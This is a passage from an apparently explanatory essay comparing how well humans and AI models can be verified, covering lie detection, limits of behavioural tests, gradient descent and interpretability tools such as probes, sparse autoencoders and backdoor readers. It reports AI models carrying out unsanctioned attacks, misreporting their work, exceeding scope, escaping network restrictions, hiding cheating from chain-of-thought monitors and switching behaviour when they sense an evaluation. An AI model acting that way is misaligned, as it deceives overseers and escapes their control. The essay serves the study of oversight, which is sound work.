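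People can also learn to beat both methods. Honts, with David Raskin and John Kircher, reported in 1994 that about half of guilty participants passed a polygraph test after at most half an hour of training in biting their tongues, pressing their toes to the floor or counting backwards by sevens during the comparison questions. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues found in 2011 that tiny movements of the fingers and toes cut the accuracy of an fMRI test from 100% to 33%. Accuracy measured on people who are not trying to beat the test is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a trained spy.

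### Consent and rights

Part of the difference between people and AI systems is legal and moral. Brown and colleagues could put a probe only into tissue that the surgeon was about to remove, or along the path of an electrode that the patient needed anyway. They limited research to 30 minutes of each operation, and participants reconfirmed their consent on the day. A developer can stop a model mid-sentence, change its activations and run it 1,000 times without anyone's consent.

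Quintin Pope notes that people have rights against intrusive examination and AI systems currently do not. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants, although it exempts government agencies. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information obtained from it. An employer who tried to inspect a candidate's mind as thoroughly as a laboratory inspects a model would break the law long before reaching the limits of the equipment.

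Those limits are still a larger obstacle than rights. A government that ignored every right could force someone into a scanner, but could not force them to listen to a story instead of counting. If instruments improve enough to work on unwilling people, rights will account for more of the remaining difference between people and AI. That difference could also shrink if legislators decided that some AI systems deserve protection.

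### Whether trust needs an inside view

People trust each other without any of these instruments. Chater and Myers point out that we ask people for reasons, put hypothetical cases to them, and check whether what they say today fits what they said yesterday, and they propose doing the same with AI systems. This works for people even though they often don't know the real cause of their actions and invent plausible reasons afterward. Chater and Myers concede that human trust rests partly on a shared make-up and history, which an AI lacks, and that a coherent, consistent speaker may still be deceiving its listeners.

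In *Trust in AI* (2022), Max Shen, then at the biotechnology company Genentech, made the stronger claim that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it, and that understanding its internals is neither. Shen describes trust in terms of a contract, which specifies the tasks a person trusts the system to do, the kind of inputs and what counts as success. Evaluating trust means estimating the probability that the system will fulfil the contract, using whatever evidence about its behaviour is available. Black-box access is enough because anyone who can run the model on any input can collect such evidence.

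Shen gives persuasive examples of people relying on something without understanding it. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and a gambler can back a chess expert on past results without following the expert's thinking. He also notes that a tester can give a program exactly the same input again, but can hardly do so with a person.

Shen's argument is weakest when the system might have its own aims. He treats an AI as a tool, so he drops benevolence and integrity, which psychologists count among the grounds for trusting a person. Both would matter again if the AI had a hidden objective. His argument also works best when the tester has plenty of examples of the situations the contract covers. Without them, he says, the tester must infer the system's behaviour from substitutes. Forethought's disloyal AI, which turns disloyal only when shown the factors of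 a number that no tester can factorise, would pass every test of its contract that anyone could run. Shen accepts that understanding the internals can reduce the testing needed and help when a contract is vague.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make a version of the case based on institutions in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. Medical boards license surgeons without any theory of how a surgeon's brain produces a decision. They rely on training, examinations and supervised practice, and afterwards on monitoring, legal liability and the power to withdraw the licence. Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators should likewise approve AI systems for particular uses, not in general, because a model that does well on one task may do badly on a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond its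 abilities.

Konrad and colleagues would require six things for approval: a defined area of use, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. They would refuse approval if any one were missing, however good the others were. Existing institutions often fall short of this standard. Of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, only 62 had documents that included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after approval. The comparison with surgeons therefore describes a possible form of AI oversight more than current practice.

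Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is as reliable. They object to making it the only test for every use. Their disagreement with supporters of inspection is small for a system that reads X-rays, but it matters more for Shulman's automated army. A medical board can strike off a surgeon after a few bad outcomes because the surgeon cannot stop it, but withdrawing approval from an army is no remedy if its first visible failure is a successful coup. The surgeon is also human, resembles the examiners and fears punishment.

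### Good behaviour under observation

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the case against relying on behaviour to assess *alignment*, the property of acting on the intended values in all circumstances. If an evaluator sees responses only in a limited set of situations, two systems with different values could respond identically in all of them and differently elsewhere. Any set of test results would then be as likely from one system as from the other, so no rule for interpreting the results could tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*.

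The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only finitely many situations, that a system can respond to signs that it is under evaluation, and that there are two systems which agree on the tested situations but not on others. The proof relies mainly on the third assumption and never uses the second. Signs of a test still matter because they give a badly disposed system an easy way to tell when to behave, which makes the third assumption realistic. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, and does not claim that tests are useless or that systems which pass them are deceptive.

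He illustrates it with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing pools of lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout but only half the time in real use. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, and the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

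The paper also bounds how differently a system can behave in tests and in real use. Let I be the amount of information, in nats, that the system's surroundings give it about which of the two settings it is in, and let V be the largest difference between the settings in the probability of any action or group of actions. Then V is at most √(2I). If the surroundings give no information, I is 0 and the system must behave the same in both settings. If I is 0.02, V is at most 0.2, so a system that never does some harmful thing in tests does it at most 20% of the time in use. If the surroundings fully reveal the setting, I is about 0.69 and the bound is above 1, which is uninformative because V can never exceed 1.

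To show that real language models can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to answer "refuse" when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and "comply" when they mentioned real use. It did so perfectly on new requests. When he reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, it gave the right answer only 15.9% of the time and usually gave neither answer. The experiment shows that such a switch can exist and that rewording the instructions may expose a crude one, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would produce a subtler one.

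Nothing in the proof refers to machines, so the theorem also applies to people. Anyone who observes a colleague sees only finitely many situations, and people behave differently when they think someone is watching. An honest accountant and a patient embezzler can have identical records for 20 years. People are also good at noticing tests. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and human judges tried to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini scored 0.83 and the humans 0.92 on the index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph.

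The formula helps to show how the conditions of observation differ between people and models. Developers control everything a model sees during a test, so they can remove any clue that turns out to matter. It is harder for them to make the test look like real use, especially for rare events such as a coup. Colleagues see a person in real situations for years, often when the person has no reason to expect scrutiny, but they cannot replay a revealing moment as a developer can. It is not obvious which setting leaks less information about when observation matters, and the answer probably varies with the situation.

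AI systems and people differ more clearly in what an evaluator can examine when behaviour is not enough. For AI, Santos-Grueiro suggests also recording internal states. If an aligned system and its imitator compute identical answers in different ways, their activations can separate them, though he does not claim that present tools can do this reliably. For a person, an examiner can use a probe that records a few hundred neurons during surgery, or a scanner that the person can defeat by counting.

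An inspector who reads only activations can still miss a difference, as in the example of the network with eight weights, and then has to read the weights. The equivalent for a person would be measuring synapse strengths.

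## Training by gradient descent as a form of control

A developer can measure every weight in a model and can also calculate, for all the weights at once, which way to change each one to get better answers. Measuring every synapse in a person's brain would match only the first of these abilities. Belrose and Pope base most of their optimism on the second. They argue that because training can change every weight, it can also change the weights that encode a secret plan, so it should remove the plan even if nobody knows it is there. If they are right, people could have good reason to trust a model that nobody knows how to interpret.

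### The argument

Parents, as Belrose points out, can't be sure that a reward or a punishment will push a child in the direction they want, and some children do the opposite just to rebel. A developer instead writes down a measure of error, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the error would change with each weight. Gradient descent then updates every weight w by the rule

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

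Here L is the error averaged over the training examples, ∂L/∂w is the gradient for the weight w (how fast the error rises as w rises), and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The rule lowers w if raising it would increase the error, and raises w if that would reduce the error.

Suppose a model with one weight, f(x) = a·x, is trained on three examples, x = 1, 2 and 3, with correct answers 2, 4 and 6. The error is the squared difference between the model's answer and the correct one, averaged over the examples. If a starts at 0, the gradient of the error with respect to a is about −18.7, and one step with a learning rate of η = 0.05 raises a to 0.93. After ten steps, a is 1.996.

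In a large model, backpropagation goes backward from the output through every layer, so the calculation includes everything that affected the answer. Belrose concludes that all of an AI's "thoughts" are transparent to gradient descent and that the method is almost impossible to trick. She therefore expects training to remove a secret plan to kill people. She wrote that gradient descent would "notice" the plan. The algorithm has no concept of a plan, so she means that the weights that do the planning have gradients like any others.

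Belrose and Pope give several reasons why gradients should work against an AI's murder plot. *AI is easy to control*, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, says the circuitry behind such a plot can be "dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance". Belrose also argues that gradient descent tends to find the simplest solution that scores well, and a murder plot does nothing to improve the ratings people give an AI's answers. Pope makes the simplicity argument in terms of depth. In a model with 32 layers, a circuit that needs 16 consecutive layers can start at any of 17 places, but a circuit that needs all 32 fits in only one way. Training therefore has more ways to arrive at shorter circuits, and a model that starts from a hidden aim and works out how to please its raters needs a longer circuit than one that just gives good answers.

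Belrose also sees a precedent in biology. An animal's reward system changes the connections in its brain directly, by simple rules, and in humans it reliably produces empathy for friends, parental instincts and a wish for revenge. For an AI, developers take the place of the reward system, and gradient descent gives them a much more precise tool.

### Parts that training leaves alone

The argument works best for a plan that affects the model's answers during training. A hidden part can also lie idle the whole time. Suppose the doubling model has one:

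f(x) = a·x + b·g(x), where g(x) = max(0, x − 999)

The function g(x) is 0 for every x up to 999, and 1 when x is 1,000. Suppose b starts at 500 and the model trains on the same three examples. For each example, with y as the right answer, the gradient for a is 2·(f(x) − y)·x and the gradient for b is 2·(f(x) − y)·g(x). Since g(x) is 0 on all three examples, the gradient for b is 0 however large the error is. Training brings a to 2 and leaves b at 500, so when x is 1,000, the trained model answers 2,500 instead of 2,000.

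Backpropagation did include b in the calculation, as Belrose says it would, but b's gradient was zero because b made no difference to any answer that the developer measured. Training can't repurpose the idle part either. That would require moving the threshold of 999, but a slight change to the threshold leaves g at 0 on all the examples, so the threshold's gradient is also zero. Similarly, if a developer trains the network with eight weights only on the three input pairs for which its second middle neuron is 0, the gradient for the −2 is always zero.

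Developers often add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · ∂L/∂w

The number λ sets the strength of the decay. If η is 0.05 and λ is 0.002, each step multiplies b by 0.9999. About 37% of b, or 184, remains after 10,000 steps, and less than 1% remains after 50,000. Decay also shrinks a, but the gradient of the error pushes it back up, and a settles at 1.9996. This illustrates Belrose's appeal to simplicity, because a weight that does nothing for the score fades even if nobody knows it is dangerous. But decay is slow, so 95% of b would remain after a final training stage of 500 steps.

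A part that is active but useless disappears much faster. If g were 1 for every input, the extra 500 would make every answer in training wrong, and gradient descent alone would bring b below 0.01 within 1,000 steps. The same would apply to a model whose secret plan kept affecting its ordinary work.

Weight decay fails when the hidden part also does something useful. Suppose the right answer for x = 3 changes from 6 to 7, and g is 1 when x is 3, 500 when x is 1,000, and 0 otherwise. The model now needs b to get the third example right. Even with weight decay, training sets b to about 0.995 and keeps it there however long it runs, so the model answers about 2,498 when x is 1,000. Some of the abilities developers most want may be like this. To run a project for someone, a model needs to plan ahead and work out what other people believe, and it could use the same abilities for a plan of its own.

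### Fitting the examples in the wrong way

Training data specify what a model should do only in the cases they include. Suppose a system gives a yes-or-no answer based on ten yes-or-no inputs, which makes 1,024 possible combinations, and the developer trains it on 1,000 of them. There are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, ways to answer the other 24, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. Belrose and Pope write that if people could observe and modify a whole brain, they could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour. To do so, they would need a measure of error that matched what they wanted, including in situations that nobody had thought to test.

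*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* describes two problems with controlling AI through training. Developers first need a target that is safe for a very powerful system to pursue, and nobody knows how to specify one. They then need to find a system that actually pursues the target, rather than one that only complied with it during training. Parents can manage without a precise target because a child already wants much the same kinds of things as they do and is unlikely to be brilliant at tricking them into giving rewards.

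Counting the possible solutions doesn't show that training will produce a bad one. Gradient descent doesn't sample the 16.8 million at random, and most of them are irregular lists of exceptions that a bias towards simplicity would rule out. The dispute is about which simple solution training will produce. Belrose and Pope expect the straightforward one, in which the model does what its raters want because training shaped it to do so. Their critics point out that "do whatever gets a high rating" is also a simple rule, and sometimes scores better.

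If raters are mistaken about 20 out of 1,000 questions, a model that always gives the true answer gets 980 approvals, and a model that says what the raters believe gets 1,000. Gradient descent moves the weights towards the higher score. An essay on the blog Cold Takes calls behaviour like the second model's "playing the training game". It argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do this is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best score. Its author would want to see researchers correctly predict such shortfalls many times before taking comfort from the claim.

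Belrose is right that a murder plot brings a model no reward from raters, and the critics' example doesn't show otherwise. But small deceptions can be rewarded whenever a rater fails to catch them, and training doesn't select against the ones that go uncaught. Neither side's argument about gradients establishes whether a habit of small deceptions would grow into a serious hidden objective.

### Children, brains and future systems

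Byrnes thinks comparing training to upbringing is misleading, because children become kind mostly through innate drives to care about others and fit in, which evolution gave them, and parents deserve almost no credit for it. The ratings used to train a chatbot reflect adults' preferences, which are related to those drives but not the same. If he is right, developers have a better tool than parents but a harder job, because they have to train into a model much of what a child is born with.

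Byrnes's more important objection is about future AI. He expects the most powerful systems to learn more as a brain does, through a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from rewards. In his version, one part of the system chooses actions and another learns to predict how well things will turn out. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the millions of thoughts they have in the meantime don't necessarily erase it. Byrnes guesses that this is because a brain revises its desires mainly by comparing each prediction of reward with the next one, a much cruder method than gradient descent. Such a system would also keep learning while it worked, so an experiment on it might be out of date as soon as it learned something new. Byrnes finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible for AI trained the way present language models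 are, though he finds some of the pessimistic ones plausible too.

Belrose thinks the argument holds for any system that developers align by optimising its weights directly rather than through rewards and punishments, not only for language models. If a system keeps learning, developers can let it learn for a while in different environments and watch what happens. She accepted that continual learning is less stable, but said that instability damages a system's abilities as well as its alignment. Critics would have to explain why it should damage alignment much more, and in ways that nobody would notice during testing. She also asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all of a person's secret desires.

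That last reply is fair, but it weakens the precedent she takes from biology. A desire that never affects what a person does never affects their rewards, so the reward system has nothing to correct, just as gradient descent had nothing to correct in b. Gradient descent is far more precise than the brain's method, but precision doesn't help with a part that doesn't affect the score.

### OpenAI's Astra models

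OpenAI has access to every weight and gradient of the models it trains, so its record is a fair test of what such access achieves. In 2023, Pope wrote that each new OpenAI assistant was more robustly aligned than the one before, and that he saw no strong reason to expect the trend to reverse suddenly.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, seemed to continue the trend. OpenAI called it better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at keeping to the actions a user has authorised. The company had changed several stages of training, from the mix of data in the first phase to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. However, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was harder to monitor than before through its *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers.

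The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got a less reassuring result. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of what it would do for a customer. Even so, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of staying in scope and worse on AISI's.

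On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not name (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

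GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that respects limits. Training could make a model more persistent but less likely to respect limits. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished task and subtracts 5 points for breaking a limit, but detects only one breach in ten. A model that can finish only by breaking the limit then gains 0.5 points on average by doing so, and nothing by stopping. The penalty would have to exceed 10 points before stopping scored higher on average. This is only one possible explanation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI still had to investigate what caused the decline.

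The company had computed every gradient that produced the model, but it discovered the problem by testing the model's behaviour and could not immediately explain it. It also detected a separate incident during training from an agent's behaviour. On 20 September the agent, which was supposed to work offline, got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

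None of this shows that GPT-6.1 Astra had a hidden objective. A model could give false accounts of its work because graders had rewarded confident reports of finished tasks. The case is evidence against the idea that gradient descent reliably trains out deception, but not against Belrose's narrower claim about murder plots.

Later releases also show how much influence OpenAI has over its models. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, this cheaper model is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what it could not do. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, less than two months after OpenAI dropped its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that by then the company had resumed training its most capable systems, with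 their internet access cut off. Belrose said that noticing a fault, correcting it and trying again makes AI safe, and OpenAI did this in a few weeks, faster than any employer could retrain a workforce.

The correction was incomplete, though. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of *evaluation awareness*, recognising that it is probably being tested. Mowshowitz argues that evaluations are becoming more misleading over time, so equal scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. Greater evaluation awareness makes that plausible, but the scores alone aren't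 enough to tell whether it happened.

Someone who knows only that a developer trained a model by gradient descent can reasonably infer that it does well on what the developer measured, in conditions like those in training. This gives the developer more influence over the model than parents or employers have over people. But the developer may not know how the model achieves its scores or how it will behave in conditions that training did not cover. To learn about an idle part like b, an inspector would have to find an input that activates it or recognise it among the weights.

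## Reading meaning from weights and activations

An inspector could spot the idle part of the doubling model at a glance because the whole formula fits on one line. A language model's file holds billions of unlabeled weights. Soares objected to the phrase "AIs are white boxes" because of this difference. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* he counted having the weights as a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined it. He also worried that researchers who study a model's internals will probably notice ways to make it more capable before they learn how to make it safe, so progress in understanding could bring dangerous systems sooner. And the first good theory of how an AI's internals work would have to hold for systems far more capable than any it had been tested on, whereas Newton's mechanics passed many tests and still failed at very high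 energies.

### A program without documentation

A critic discussing Belrose's 2023 essay compared a trained model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Programmers write software in a readable language, with comments and meaningful names, and a compiler translates it into processor instructions, discarding the comments and most of the names. The critic imagined giving a software engineer a terabyte of compiled code to study in any way they liked. The critic predicted that most engineers would call it closer to a black box than a white one, even though they could read every bit and step through the program as it ran.

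Belrose replied that such a file is a white box in a minimal sense but very hard to reshape. Changing what the program does would first require understanding much of how it works, and its author might have scrambled the code on purpose. A network is easier to reshape because it is *differentiable*, meaning that its output changes smoothly as each weight changes, which makes gradient descent possible. A compiled program has no gradient to follow, and changing one bit of an instruction usually does nothing or breaks the program.

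The critic answered that being easy to reshape has almost nothing to do with being easy to understand. An old thermostat with a jammed dial is simple to understand but impossible to adjust, while a sealed box covered in knobs is easy to adjust but hard to understand. For verification, the critic has the stronger argument, because an inspector needs to know what a model does now, before any further training. But differentiability can help an inspector too. The calculation that shows how an answer depends on each weight also shows how it depends on each activation, and researchers have since used it to develop a method for reading activations.

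### A worm and a microprocessor

Biologists have a much older example of data without understanding in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Most adults have 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections in 1986. Forty years later, biologists still can't compute from the map what a worm will do next. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, and often not whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how other neurons responded, for more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that reach cells they aren't directly connected to.

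The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because the worm's map is like a diagram of a network without the weights. An AI developer has the weights and can compute every signal. The worm therefore shows how much can be learned from incomplete data, but not whether complete data would be enough.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip whose workings engineers already understand. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I computer and an early Atari games console. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three games, then removed them one at a time to see what stopped working. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the rest stopped only one or two. Each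 transistor does a small part of some general job that any game might need, such as adding two numbers, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some are specialised for *Donkey Kong*. The other methods also found patterns in the data that revealed little about how the chip works. Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and could repeat any experiment, so missing data cannot explain these failures.

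A language model is easier to inspect than the chip in one respect. The console reads *Donkey Kong* from a cartridge, so nobody could have found the game in the transistors, whereas what a language model has learned is in its weights. Researchers also no longer rely on methods borrowed from neuroscience, and have developed several for neural networks. But the warning about removal still applies to these methods. If deleting part of a model stops it from lying, that part may do something much more general, such as keeping track of what people believe.

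### The model's own account

In the simplest method, which needs no access to activations, a person or a second model reads a model's written chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor reading one model's reasoning caught 95% of that model's attempts to cheat on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for incriminating reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

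A model's explanation can also leave out what determined its answer. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put hints about the right answer in test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Explanations can be wrong even without any intent to deceive. Another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one set of internal steps estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

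GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although OpenAI could read every weight of both models. A method that relies on what a model writes can therefore get worse from one release to the next even when white-box access stays the same.

### Probes

A probe reads one concept from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from texts that they have labelled, for example as honest or deceptive, and fit a formula that separates the two groups:

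p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of the same length that the researchers fit to the examples, and b is a fixed offset. Computing w·h means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. If h is (0.5, 2, −1), w is (1, 1.5, 0.5) and b is −2, then w·h + b is 1 and p is 0.73, so the probe's estimate is a 73% probability that the text is deceptive.

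Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained such probes on the 70-billion-weight model Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. Their probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on the index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, well above the polygraph's median scores. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

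That looks like strong evidence for the comparative reading of the claim, but the two tests are not equally hard. The examples of deception came from scenarios researchers had set up, in which the model had obvious reasons to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged that the probe did not perform well enough to be a robust defence. The problem with screening innocent employees also applies here. If a service produced a million responses and 100 of them were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest ones.

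A probe can only detect the concept its makers thought to look for. It can also find information that the model contains but doesn't use.

### More concepts than neurons

A more ambitious approach is to list everything a model represents. Researchers hoped at first that each neuron would stand for one concept. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers studying image models before 2021 found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels. When Anthropic's researchers then looked at language models, they found a few neurons that made sense, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

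The explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its value alone doesn't identify any of them. To test for a concept, a reader multiplies the activation by that concept's direction. If only A is present, the results are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. If A and B are both present, each gives 0.5. If all three are present, the patterns cancel to (0, 0) and the reader can't detect any of them. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. A network with thousands of neurons has room for an enormous number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

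A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list of directions. It is a small network that takes an activation vector h and rewrites it as

h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + error

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. For any given activation, almost all the fᵢ are 0. Training minimizes the error plus a penalty on the fᵢ, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with few features. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance. After training, a person or an AI model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent.

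An inspector misses any part of a model's computation that falls into the equation's error term. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of the model's concepts at best.

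Confidence in sparse autoencoders fell in 2025. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained them on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values, and in one case found that only 30% of the features matched. The features are therefore partly a product of the method, and the absence of a "deception" feature from one list is weak evidence about the model. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes beat sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests, and made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Unlike probes, autoencoders can still find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

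### Asking a second model

Researchers can train one language model to answer questions about another's activations, rather than naming features one by one. The trained model takes an activation vector and a question, such as what the other model is about to do, and answers in a sentence or two. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced this approach in 2024 as LatentQA. Adam Karvonen and colleagues scaled it up in 2025, calling their models Activation Oracles, and found that training on more varied tasks made them better at kinds of questions they had not seen. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that the best of these models match other white-box methods on auditing tasks.

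When a second model is asked about a model's activations, its answers are easy to read but hard to check, because it can produce a plausible sentence with no basis in the activations. One way to check is to have one network turn an activation into text and another turn the text back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. This check can still miss an invented detail when the rest of the text is accurate.

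The activation-reading methods described so far work only while the model is processing an input, so they would miss the idle part of the doubling model unless someone happened to try a number above 999. Kabra and colleagues therefore trained a language model to read another network's weights without running that network. They were looking for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours set off by a particular input, the trigger.

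The model that read the weights was a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 3 billion weights of its own. The networks it examined had one layer and about 2,000 weights, and sorted sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The first test was whether it could work out a network's answer from the weights. When it had to do a whole stage of the calculation in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring the weights. When it did only the multiplications and ordinary code did the rest, its accuracy reached 99% on networks it had never seen. It could access the values of the weights, but couldn't chain many operations together by itself.

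For the safety tests, Kabra and colleagues trained the reader to answer 17 fixed questions, for example whether a network had dead neurons or an unusually strong path through its attention stage. They trained it on about 4,400 networks without backdoors, some normal and others with harmless oddities, and tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. When all the backdoors were of the simplest kind, it scored 0.93 on the polygraph index. At one threshold it caught 94% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean networks. The table shows its results on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, compared with two statistics that anyone can calculate from the weights.

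| Kind of backdoor | Overall size of the weights | Statistic designed for attention backdoors | Kabra and colleagues' reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the text | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to look normal on such statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end of the text | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weak backdoor that may fail to work | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The designed statistic did best on the backdoors it was meant for, but did only about as well as guessing when the attacker used another route or accepted a less reliable backdoor. The reader did moderately well on all four. That makes it useful when the attacker's method is unknown, but its false alarms would be a serious problem for an inspector. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one.

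Kabra and colleagues also think the reader detects a backdoor's side effects in the weights rather than the backdoor itself. Scale is a bigger obstacle, because they expect feeding in every weight to become impractical beyond a few million weights, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 4 million times as many weights as their test networks.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method of reading activations that depends on differentiability, the property Belrose had pointed to. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the method for general readers, and Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is the technical paper. The name comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that a person is unaware of.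 Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can read, so that the person can talk about it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether language models have something that works similarly, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. A *Jacobian* is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one number in the model's last layer rises when one number in an earlier layer rises slightly. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues computed

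J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

over 1,000 texts, and over all pairs of a token and the same or a later token. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, J_ℓ would have about 17 million entries. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into scores for words. The output is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves what the activation generally disposes the model to say. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and works poorly in earlier layers.

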